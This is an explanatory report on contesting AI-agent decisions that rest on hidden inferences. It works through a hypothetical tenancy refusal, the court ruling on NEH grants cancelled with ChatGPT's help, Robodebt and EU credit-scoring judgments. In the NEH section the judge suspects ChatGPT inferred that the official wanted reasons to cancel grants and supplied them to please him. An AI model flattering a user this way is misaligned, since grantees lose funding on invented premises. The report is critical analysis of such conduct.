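# Making AI agent decisions contestable when they rest on unstated inferences

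## What an unstated inference is and what it takes to challenge one

AI agents are programs that use a language model to take steps in the world. Unlike chatbots, which only answer, they send messages, refuse applications, file reports and block accounts. To act on a person, an agent usually has to fill gaps in what it knows about them with its own inferences, which the person may never hear of. Researchers and regulators use "contestability" to mean the ability to challenge an automated action as wrong and have someone reverse it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest certain decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and Australia made contestability one of the eight principles in its AI ethics framework. What contestability requires in practice is less settled. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller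 (2021) analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government's consultation and found agreement that contestability protects individuals, but no consensus on what it is.

### A refused tenancy

In a hypothetical case, a letting agency uses an AI agent to screen applicants for a flat. One applicant has had the same job for nine years, but her employer changed its name from Pellam Logistics to Norrow Freight in April. She uploads six monthly payslips, three with each name. The agent infers that she changed jobs in April and that her income is therefore unstable, and it emails her a refusal.

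This decision has four parts. The input is the six payslips, and everything on them is correct. The inferred premises are "she changed jobs" and "her income is unstable", conclusions that the agent drew and that its action depends on. The agency's rule is to decline applicants without a stable income. The action is the refusal. An inferred premise becomes an unstated inference when the notice, explanation or record that reaches the applicant leaves it out. The applicant is the affected person, meaning anyone who bears the consequences of an agent's action, whether or not they use the agent. The agency is the operator, which runs the agent and can undo what it did.

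The two premises can fail separately. Even if she had changed jobs, her pay might have stayed steady. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) make the same point about hiring in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. In their example, an employer uses a model to predict how long people will stay in a job, interprets one applicant's low forecast as a lack of diligence, and rejects the application. They argue that applying a general pattern to one person, attributing a quality to that person and deciding what to do about it are different steps, and that each needs its own support. Even an accurate forecast would therefore provide only part of the support needed to reject the applicant.

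### Four notices

How far the applicant gets depends first on what the agency sends her.

| Notice | What she can do with it |
|---|---|
| "We have declined your application." | Ask why, or look for another flat. She has nothing to argue against. |
| "We have declined your application because of your income." | Send bank statements or offer a guarantor. She will probably defend the size of her salary, which nobody doubted. |
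| "We have declined your application because you recently changed jobs and your income is unstable." | Recognise the mistake and deny it, though she has to guess where it came from. |
| "Your payslips name Pellam Logistics until March and Norrow Freight from April. We took this as a change of job, and so as unstable income." | Send the certificate of the company's change of name. |

The notice that gives only a category of reason may waste the most effort of the four, because it leads her to prove something irrelevant. The large gain comes from showing her the premise itself. She knows about the change of name and the agency does not, so this is also the easiest way for the agency to check the premise. As Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) write in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, "A person who cannot see the inference cannot ask for its correction."

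*People — not computers — should be deciding* (CalMatters, 2026), a guest commentary from California, describes automated screening that leaves rejected families with little they can do. Conditional approvals can rest on unstated inferences as easily as refusals can. *Adverse credit accounts for 30% of tenant referencing declines* (Loc, 2026) reports that in data from the lettings platform Propoly, about 62% of tenants passed their checks outright, 29% were approved with conditions and 6.4% were refused.

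### Four grounds of challenge

Small changes to the tenancy case produce four different complaints, and they call for different evidence.

The first ground is a *false input*. Suppose someone at the agency had attached another applicant's payslips to her file. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) formalises this ground for loans, and the same form fits tenancies. Write *r* for the details on file, *t* for the true details, *p* for the model's estimate that the tenant will pay, and τ for the pass mark. She was refused because *p*(*r*) was below τ. If *p*(*t*) is above τ, she passes under the operator's own model, and an operator who still refuses her has to cast doubt on the model it relies on. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) suggests catching such errors by showing people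 their record and asking whether it is right.

That would not have helped the woman whose employer was renamed, because her payslips are accurate and her complaint is about a *false inference*. Mukundan and colleagues describe a job applicant who accepts that an employment history is accurate but disputes what the employer infers from it. A right to correct the record doesn't help that person, because the record has no error. The woman with the renamed employer needs a fact from outside the file. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. The decision was reasonable given what the operator had, but is no longer reasonable once the new fact is considered. In a medical example from Huang and Grote, a model predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan because vegan diets often lack iron. This patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so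 the general pattern does not apply to him.

Some inferences, such as "unstable" or "lacks integrity", are much harder to refute than an inferred job change because no certificate can disprove them. Mukundan and colleagues would therefore require the institution to support such a claim, rather than the person to disprove it. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) likewise puts the burden of proof on the operator.

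Another kind of complaint concerns a *true inference that should not have been used*. For example, an agent might infer from maternity pay on an applicant's payslips that she has a baby, and mark her down for it. Correcting the inference won't help her, because it is true. Darapaneni and colleagues examine a loan-servicing agent that has no field for gender but infers from names and addresses that certain borrowers are probably women. In their synthetic log of 6,000 accounts, the agent proposed freezes and other adverse steps about 6 percentage points more often for borrowers inferred to be women than for those inferred to be men at the same level of risk. They planted this bias to test whether an audit would find it, so the figure does not estimate how real lenders' agents behave.

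The same log also contains 902 accounts with the wrong gender, and the agent took an adverse step against 314 of them. A man whose account the agent froze because it inferred he was a woman can object both that the inference is false and that the decision is discriminatory, since British equality law, for example, also covers characteristics a person is only perceived to have. If he only proves that he is a man, he may get his account back, but the practice of freezing accounts because of gender continues. Under a proposed right to reasonable inferences, which Mukundan and colleagues build on, a conclusion would have to be relevant and acceptable as well as reliable.

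The last kind of fault is a *bad rule*. The applicant did change jobs, her income does vary, and the agency may lawfully consider both. Declining everyone in that position is still a poor policy, because it turns away people with a year's rent in the bank. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) notes that a person can challenge a rule without reference to any particular input. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such challenges aside. They hold operators to the operators' own standards, which gives an individual some leverage in a negotiation but no way to challenge the standards themselves. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of real disputes, people often challenged a system's purpose or the practices of the institution behind it, however well the technology performed. A lone applicant is weakest in this kind of challenge, and it is where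 joining with others to press a general complaint, which *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) calls collective contestation, makes most sense.

### How agents differ from scoring models

Hidden judgments about tenants and borrowers existed before AI agents. A conventional scoring model computes a number from a fixed list of variables, such as months with the current employer, rent as a share of income and missed payments. The formula may be secret, but the list is set in advance and is the same for everyone, so an applicant could in principle ask for her values and find "months with current employer: 3". Two of the remedies that Freiesleben and colleagues propose, showing people the values on file and letting them test other values, suit this kind of system.

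An agent has no such list. It opens the payslips, notices two employers' names, and perhaps mentions a job change in its reasoning, the text a language model produces before it acts. It then enters "unstable income" in the agency's database. Three steps later, or in next month's application for a different flat, it reads that entry as though a member of staff had put it there. Nobody designed a "changed jobs" variable or asked the agent to look for one. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives an everyday example: an agent suggests a run, the user declines, and the agent may have learned something about the user's health. Storing such conclusions in memory makes them harder to delete.

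The premise can be hard to find even in a complete log. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), a paper on simulated household robots, presents a framework built specifically to extract implicit assumptions from a model's reasoning text. Darapaneni and colleagues add that a model may act on an attribute it never puts into words, in which case no log contains it.

An agent's assumptions also depend on what its tools show it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested this with requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation. When only one record matched, 36 earlier agents went ahead in 80% of runs. When two matched, they still went ahead in 54% of runs if the search displayed one record and a count of two, and in 20% if it displayed both. Three of the newest models never went ahead in either of these two-record conditions. But when the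 search returned only the first match, with no sign of another, the same three went ahead in 93% to 100% of runs.

Better models alone will not close that last gap. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound: if everything an agent can read is the same in two situations, it will act equally often in both until it asks someone. They studied agents carrying out a user's request, but the bound also applies to agents judging an applicant. For example, a change of job and a change of company name can produce the same six payslips. An agent that can read only the payslips cannot tell the two apart by reasoning, but searching the company register or asking the applicant would show which one happened.

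Agents do have one advantage over scoring models here. A scoring model has no input for a change-of-name certificate, and its operator has no tested way to decide how much the certificate should count. An agent can read the certificate and take it into account, though it may not give it the proper weight.

### Explaining, justifying, contesting and recourse

Four words that often blur together come apart in the tenancy case.

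An explanation sets out what led to the refusal, here two names, a supposed job change and a finding of unstable income. A justification gives reasons why the refusal was acceptable, for instance that landlords need tenants who can keep up the rent. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, illustrates the difference with a bank loan. The explanation is that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income, and the justification is the responsible-lending policy behind the limit. Someone can challenge the explanation by showing that the figure is wrong, or the justification by appealing to a norm that should override the policy. Huang and Grote use "justification" more broadly, to mean the case for using a model on a whole population. An applicant can fairly ask the letting agency to make that case too, but can hardly settle the question alone.

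Recourse is advice on how to get a better result next time. In this case it might be "Apply again when you have been with your employer for six months." Freiesleben and colleagues point out that recourse assumes the decision is correct, whereas contesting it allows that it may be wrong. The advice would look helpful in an email, but it is absurd for a woman who has been in her job for nine years.

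Contesting a decision means asking for an action already taken to be reversed. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision, and they define contestability by the lower standard. The certificate clearly meets that standard, and probably the higher one too, because the job change was the only support for "unstable income". If the agent had also counted two missed rent payments against her, the certificate would still justify a review but might not overturn the decision. She also needs somewhere to send the certificate. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* treats a channel for intervention as a requirement in addition to any explanation or justification. Lyons and colleagues likewise count avenues of challenge and a review process as part of contestability, so contestability is broader than recourse.

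### Five questions for any case

Such channels are scarce, or at least hard to find. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, reviewed 63 public documents about agents, most of them research papers. Records of what the agent did were clearly present in 37, but a way to challenge an action and have it reviewed was clearly present in only one, which was a general design framework rather than an account of a working agent. The sample was hand-picked, one person did the coding, and operators may have procedures they do not publish, but the gap is large. Social media users had already reported similar problems. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 users in which many of the 230 who appealed a platform's decision had trouble, often because they could not find instructions for appealing or got no answer.

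A challenge can therefore break down at several points, and five questions locate the break:

1. Did the person learn of the action?
2. Did they learn of the premise it depended on?
3. Did they learn of the evidence for that premise?
4. Could they reach someone able to change the outcome?
5. What happened?

The tenancy case fails at the second question if the applicant receives only the barest notice. It passes the first three if she receives the fullest one, but she can still lose the flat if her certificate sits unread in an inbox until another tenant has signed.

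## Humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT's help

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had already awarded to scholars, museums and universities. Officials selected most of them on the premise that the projects related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and used ChatGPT for much of the sorting. The letters to grantees mentioned neither the premise nor ChatGPT. Grantees sued, and on 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, declared the cancellations unlawful. The 143-page *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) reconstructs from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony how officials reached the premise and who saw it.

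Officials put questions to a chatbot, copied its answers into a spreadsheet and sent the cancellation letters themselves, so no autonomous agent took part. But the cancellations rested on a language model's conclusions, as an agent's actions can. The model drew a conclusion about each project from a short text, and the people who lost the money had no chance to respond to it.

### One question for every project

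In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end DEI grants as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each award made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection to DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology". On 12 March two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit set up to cut spending. Neither had worked in government or judged a humanities project before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted the grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

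Fox used ChatGPT to assess the grants that NEH staff had marked "N/A". He submitted a short description of each grant with the same question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual answer of under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. He did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure what ChatGPT understood by it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

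The words "at all" meant that almost any mention of a people or a culture could count as related to DEI. Without a definition of DEI, the model also had to interpret the term, and its interpretation could change from one project to the next.

One grant was for a history of how plastics makers got American cities to rewrite their building codes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT's answer was "Yes", because the description "highlights how the plastics industry influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics", and it ended with the tag "#DEI". This is a fair summary of the project, but it doesn't explain how plastics relate to DEI. Another team planned to use multispectral imaging to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses, and the link to DEI was a mention of "Jewish thought". A medical history library in Minnesota wanted to digitise flap books, which have paper parts that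 the reader lifts, so that they would still work on a screen. ChatGPT's rationale was that this meant "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". The model seems to have applied a word about including people to a type of book.

Two projects about veterans come close to a controlled comparison. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a series of discussions on the experiences of Chinese American veterans, explaining that it would "uplift and recognize" their contributions. It answered "No" for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read war literature, explaining that "This initiative focuses on veterans." The programmes also differed in format, but the explanations suggest that ethnicity led to the different answers.

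McMahon suspected that the model had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them to please him. McMahon based this guess on the poor quality of the answers, and the "No" for West Texas is slight evidence against it. It would take experiments to find out whether a one-line rationale matches what actually produced a "Yes", and nobody ran any here.

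The plastics history's author would have struggled to refute the premise even with the rationale in hand. The description on file was accurate, so there was no record to correct, and there was no definition of DEI to check the answer against. Mukundan and colleagues would make the institution support this sort of premise, instead of asking the person to disprove it.

### What the acting chairman and the grantees learned

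Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings in a spreadsheet with columns headed "Yes / No DEI?" and "DEI Rationale". He gave the lists to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman. McDonald therefore saw the premises, but he testified that he had been unaware of ChatGPT's part and that he did not consider AI a suitable tool for choosing grants to cancel.

McDonald still noticed the weak rationales. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that where the spreadsheet showed no DEI component, "there is no justification for canceling the project's funding", but he conceded in the same email that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Testifying later under oath, McDonald agreed that several of the rationales lawyers showed him did not hold up, and said that the one for the flap books "mischaracterizes the grant".

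So a sceptical reader could catch the errors from a single line of text but had no power to act on them. The two men who had that power seem not to have checked. McMahon notes that the government could not name one grant that Fox kept because he had read ChatGPT's rationale and disagreed with it. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants to cancel and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, largely archival projects such as the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein. By the judge's count, 1,057 grants were cancelled because of the DEI label, and the rest because the Biden administration had awarded them.

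DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, sent them from an address outside NEH's official channels and, according to McDonald, typed his name at the bottom. In one version, they told grantees that their project no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, that it materially failed to comply with the terms of the grant, and that NEH was redirecting its funds to further the President's agenda. That version cited an executive order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy, not the one on DEI, and included neither the label nor the rationale.

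Accusing grantees of failing to comply with their grant terms was arguably worse than giving no reason, because DOGE had not checked whether any had broken those terms. A grantee who took the accusation seriously would have gathered receipts and progress reports to rebut it, though it had played no part in the decision to cancel the grant. The tenant who is told only that her income is the problem is in much the same position.

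The letter gave McDonald's email address for "only urgent questions", though he could not change the outcome. NEH's chief information officer did tell one grantee that DOGE had cancelled the award and that NEH's own staff had not realised it was happening, but this did not explain why the award was cancelled.

### Twenty-seven documents, then 3,700 more

The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), two other scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven individual grantees sued in May 2025. A court reviewing a federal agency's decision works from the administrative record, meaning everything the decision-makers directly or indirectly considered. The government produced 27 documents, which contained nothing about who had chosen the grants, by what criteria or with what tools.

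In December 2025 McMahon ruled that this could not be the whole record. She ordered the government to complete it and allowed the plaintiffs to seek further evidence, which led to about 3,700 more documents and testimony from the officials. Only this court-ordered disclosure revealed the keyword searches, the prompt and the column of rationales. In March 2026, eleven months after grantees lost the money, the court released spreadsheets in which they could look up the entry on their own project for the first time (linked in ACLS, 2026).

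The disclosed emails and depositions changed the case. Earlier in 2025, when there was little evidence on record, the judge had found that the plaintiffs were not yet likely to prove that DOGE acted without authority. With the new evidence, she ruled for them on that claim without a trial. The free-speech claim depended less on this evidence, since she had thought it likely to succeed even before ChatGPT came up.

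Much of this depended on records Fox happened to keep, in which he had saved the descriptions and the answers side by side. McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh also used the messaging app Signal, which automatically deleted some of their messages. The judge criticised the practice but imposed no penalty, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages. If Fox had saved only a list of grants to cancel, an order to disclose everything would have produced only that list. The usefulness of a right to see the decision record therefore depends on what the operator keeps in it.

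### What American law asks of a stated reason

The order to complete the record drew on Supreme Court cases about the reasons public bodies must give. Those cases predate chatbots, and each would treat a premise such as "this project relates to DEI" quite differently.

*Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) would require the most. New Yorkers on welfare had challenged how the city cut off their payments. The Court held that due process entitled them, before the payments stopped, to a notice detailing the reasons and a hearing where they could give evidence and question adverse witnesses. An impartial official then had to state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it. The Court was concerned with recipients who said that officials were relying on "incorrect or misleading factual premises", much as in the plastics case. Under this standard, NEH would have had to tell the historian that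 it took the project to be about DEI, and why, while there was still time to reply. The government would have had difficulty defending that premise at the hearing, because its natural witness was Fox, who could not explain what ChatGPT meant by DEI.

*Goldberg*, however, protects only people who are legally entitled to a benefit, and the Court stressed that welfare recipients might have nothing else to live on. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court let the government stop disability benefits before holding a full hearing. A research grant may not qualify for even that much protection, and McMahon did not decide a claim of this kind.

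Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts must judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a utility company's managers benefit from shares they bought during the company's reorganisation, saying that earlier court decisions ruled this out. They did not, and the Supreme Court refused to let the Commission defend its order on other grounds. NEH therefore could not have cancelled a grant for one reason and then defended the cancellation in court with a DEI connection found afterwards.

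But *Chenery* does little to expose a premise that an agency is content to keep hidden. An agency that wrote "our priorities have changed" can stand by those words. A challenger who wins may still get the same result. In that case, the Commission reconsidered and reached the same conclusion with better reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation that connects the facts to its decision. The government had dropped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because manufacturers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. Regulators had never considered requiring airbags alone, so the Court told them to reconsider. The plastics rationale would probably fail this test immediately.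 NEH would have to explain how building codes relate to DEI, and then justify cancelling an award it had already made. A merely doubtful premise is more likely to survive, because judges check whether the agency reasoned its way to its conclusion and do not substitute their own.

The closest precedent for an unstated inference is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The commerce secretary said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights. Evidence showed that he had wanted the question first and then looked for a department to request it. The Court found the stated reason contrived. McMahon quotes the Court's insistence on "genuine justifications for important decisions". The NEH letters failed that standard even where ChatGPT's answer was right, because they concealed how DOGE had chosen the grants.

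Evidence of a hidden premise can be hard to get. Courts normally rely on the record an agency provides, and they require a strong showing of bad faith before questioning officials about their motives. A person may therefore need some sign of the premise before a judge will help look for it. The NEH plaintiffs had an unusually good sign, because the government had cancelled 1,400 grants and its record did not show anyone choosing which ones to cancel.

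These duties also apply only to public bodies. The letting agency that turned away the woman with the renamed employer would have to give reasons for its decision only if another law required it.

### What the court decided

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds. First, officials violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants because they thought the projects expressed a DEI viewpoint or because they associated the projects with the Biden administration. Second, DOGE violated equal protection by using race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation as reasons to cancel grants. Third, DOGE had no authority over the grants because Congress gave that power to NEH's chairperson, and the judge called McDonald's name on the letters "a fig leaf".

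The judge rejected outright the government's argument that any bias in the labels was ChatGPT's doing. Officials chose the tool, wrote the question and adopted the answers, so in constitutional terms the classifications were the government's own. Without such a ruling, operators of AI agents might make the same argument. But this is one trial court's ruling, and it relies on people having adopted the model's answers and acted on them. When an agent draws a conclusion and acts on it within seconds, nobody adopts the conclusion before the agent acts. A court would need another basis for attributing the conclusion to the operator, most likely the decision to let the agent act.

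The judge could rule without deciding which grants were really about DEI. "It did not matter whether the characterization was correct," she wrote. She cited *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), in which police superiors had demoted an officer because they mistakenly believed he was campaigning against the mayor. The Supreme Court let him sue despite their mistake. Similarly, the plastics historian and the organisers of the Chinese American veterans' discussions both won because the government could not lawfully act on the DEI label. More than a thousand grantees therefore did not have to argue about what DEI means. The judge also found, under equal protection, that the cancellations would fail even the most lenient test, which asks only whether a classification is rationally connected to a legitimate aim. She wrote of the ground for cancelling the Chinese American veterans' grant, "That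 is not a rational basis for terminating a federal humanities grant."

Judge McMahon did not decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious, because the other grounds gave the plaintiffs everything they were asking for. The Authors Guild's side had argued that cancelling grants en masse without considering them individually violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act. But in 2025 the Supreme Court had issued emergency orders in other grant disputes which suggested that such claims might belong in a different court. The plaintiffs acknowledged the problem and kept the point open for an appeal. ACLS announced a victory "on all counts", which is true of its own surviving claims but not of this one. The undecided claim was still useful, because review under the Act required a complete record.

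The judgment requires the government to withdraw the termination letters and forbids it to cancel the same grants again on similar grounds. It covers all the affected grantees, including those who never sued, and the government must send each of them written notice of the ruling. It does not order the government to pay. A grantee who is still owed money may have to bring a separate case in the Court of Federal Claims.

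The ruling came late for some grantees. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, had won $60,000 to write a book about a 1962 temple theft, and said that NEH required her to take a year's leave for it. Her grant was due to run until 30 April 2026, a week before the ruling.

John Vile reported in the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (30 June 2026) that NEH had begun to restore the grants, and he mentioned no appeal by the government. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the plaintiffs have their own appeal, which ACLS filed in August 2025 after the judge dismissed part of the original case. It concerns the closing of NEH offices and programmes, not the cancelled grants, and the appeals court set the argument for 29 May 2026.

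### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, pursued people for supposed overpayments of benefit by assuming that they had earned their yearly income evenly, a much simpler inference than ChatGPT's. Someone might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lose the job and spend the next 13 on benefit, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the tax office's figure for the year, A$13,000, over 26 fortnights assigns A$500 to each, including those on benefit. If benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned (the real rules were more complicated), the person seems to have been overpaid A$250 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, and gets a demand for A$3,250 without owing anything. As with the plastics history, accurate data led to a wrong conclusion. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, in its *Report* (2023), described how recipients had to hunt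 for old payslips to disprove such debts, and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It recommended that agencies using automated decisions explain the process in plain language, publish the rules for experts to examine and give people a clear path to review. Averaging was a single rule, so one successful challenge could in principle have ended it for everybody. Yet when tribunal members began to reject averaged debts in 2017, the department did not appeal and kept averaging until November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

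## An Austrian credit score and the right to know how data were used

In the European Union, the GDPR requires private companies as well as public bodies to explain certain automated decisions to the people they affect. The leading judgment on how much they must explain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. The case arose from a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month.

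### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a contract with a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated credit assessment by a company now named Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

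Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The company gave her no further information, but Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, so CK sued again.

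Vienna's Administrative Court, which heard this second case, saw clear signs that the explanation given to CK was misleading, not merely thin. The information she received showed very good credit, but the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. A customer who trusted that information would have blamed the phone operator rather than the profile.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what Dun & Bradstreet should hand over. The expert's answer included the data the company had used (date of birth, address, sex and so on), the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The company would also provide a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. But the formula was arguably a trade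 secret, and the list of scores would contain other people's data. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how far CK's rights went.

### What the company must explain

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. Paragraph 1(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Lawyers long disputed what that phrase meant. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in a 2017 paper that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of automated decisions.

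On 27 February 2025 the Court held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it reached for them. It reasoned that people must understand the reasons for an automated decision before they can properly use their Article 22 rights to state their view of it and contest it. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it had used.

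The Court said it might be enough to tell CK how much different data would have changed the result. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise or intelligible. A company that uses a complex system is not excused from explaining the result because of that complexity.

"We gave your data equal weighting" plainly fails this test. This explanation, with invented details, might pass: "We rated you low mainly because you moved eight months ago and many people at your new address have left bills unpaid." CK could reply that she had moved into a large block and had never met the people who owed money.

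CK had a different remedy for the contradictory score. The profile behind the refusal was her personal data even though Dun & Bradstreet had generated it, so she could request it under the general right of access in Article 15. If that profile differed from the score she had received, the company had to explain how it had produced the profile.

The Court gave CK less help with checking whether an explanation is true. An explanation must describe what was "actually applied", so a false one is unlawful, but the Court did not entitle her to the formula or to other people's scores, which she might need to show that an explanation is false. It left that checking largely to data protection authorities and judges. A company that invokes trade secrets or other people's privacy can't decide alone what to withhold. It must give the disputed information to an authority or a judge, who weighs the interests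 and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. A customer who suspects a false explanation may still need persistence to get it examined.

### When a score counts as a decision

The phone operator, not Dun & Bradstreet, had turned CK down. A scoring company can still owe an explanation because of an earlier judgment, *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), from December 2023. In that case, a lender had turned down a German woman, and she asked SCHUFA, a large credit agency, how it had scored her. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, refused to reveal the factors and their weights, and pointed out that its clients made the decisions.

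The Court answered that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the borrower could be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency would not have to.

After the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, CK's case went back to the Vienna court, which had to specify what the company must do. Austria's Federal Administrative Court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, had suspended another complaint to wait for the Court of Justice. On 28 May 2025 the Austrian court ordered a credit agency to provide a proper explanation within four weeks, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. The agency had denied making automated decisions, and the complainant's scores emerged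 only during the proceedings. The judges rejected the agency's claim of trade secrecy because it had neither identified the secrets nor submitted them for review. The complaint dated from December 2018, so the complainant waited almost six and a half years for an order to explain.

*Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, published by datenschutz notizen, reports that in September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority banned the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring one complainant for use in automated decisions without the complainant's consent. The ban deals with the premise more thoroughly than any explanation could, but it applies only to one person and one agency.

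Other courts have read *SCHUFA* narrowly. An appeal court in Nuremberg held in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) that a score does not count as a decision merely because it might influence the client's decision. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), took the same view on 11 June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit rating in April 2019. Its system could automatically stop customers with poor ratings from paying by invoice or in instalments. The lower court had thought this enough to require an explanation from the credit agency. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established whether anyone had made a decision about the man or how it had affected him.

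That reading is defensible, since Article 15(1)(h) concerns decisions and not ratings in general. But it leaves the right weakest where the decision is hard to notice. A shopper with a poor rating may find no "pay by invoice" button at the checkout and have no way of knowing that other customers have one. He has to discover that a decision was made before he can ask what it was based on.

### Seeing an inference and correcting it

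The right to an explanation applies only to solely automated decisions. The general right to see and correct personal data has no such limit, so it matters whether an inferred premise counts as personal data. Two judgments of the Court of Justice support different answers.

In *YS and Others* (2014), three people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands asked to see the internal memos about their cases. In each memo, a case officer set out the applicant's details and a legal analysis for the colleague who would decide. The Court held that the details were personal data but the analysis was not. It reasoned that the right of access exists so that people can check whether data about them are correct, and that an applicant can't check and correct a legal analysis in that way. The applicants could therefore see their own names, birth dates and nationalities, which they presumably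 already knew, but had no data protection right to the reasoning.

The Court interpreted personal data more broadly in *Nowak* (2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The Court held that his answers and any comments by the examiner were his personal data. Personal data includes opinions and assessments as well as facts, provided they relate to a person through their content, purpose or effect. An examiner's comments meet this test because they are about the candidate's performance and can affect the candidate's career.

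One way to reconcile the judgments is to separate an evaluation of a person from the application of a rule to that person. "Her income is unstable" then resembles the examiner's comment, and she may see it. "Applicants with unstable income do not meet our criteria, so we should decline" is closer to the Dutch officer's analysis. An AI agent may well write both in one sentence, and an operator that wanted to disclose as little as possible could dispute where the evaluation ends and the rule begins. The 2025 judgment makes that argument harder to win, at least for credit profiles, because the Court treated CK's profile as data she could ask to see.

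Correcting an inference is harder than seeing it. Nowak could not use data protection law to improve his wrong answers, because they accurately recorded what he knew on the day. The Court said a candidate could correct errors such as a mix-up with someone else's script, missing pages or a comment that did not record what the examiner really thought. All of these are faults in the record rather than in the examiner's judgement.

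The tenant whose employer changed its name can have "She changed jobs in April" corrected by sending the certificate, because it is a factual claim. "Her income is unstable" is an opinion, and by the standard in *Nowak* that entry is accurate as long as the agent did reach that conclusion. The agency ought to drop the opinion once it has corrected the job change, but the GDPR's article on correction doesn't expressly require anyone to redo a conclusion after correcting the facts it was based on. The same article lets people add a statement to incomplete data, so she could attach her certificate to the entry.

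Predictions are harder still to correct. Suppose a lender estimates that a borrower has a 12% chance of defaulting. If the estimate is sound, about 88 of every 100 such borrowers will repay, so one borrower's full repayment doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. A borrower whom the lender refuses doesn't get the chance to repay. To challenge the figure, she would need to show that the method is unreliable or unsuited to people like her, and the lender holds most of the evidence for that.

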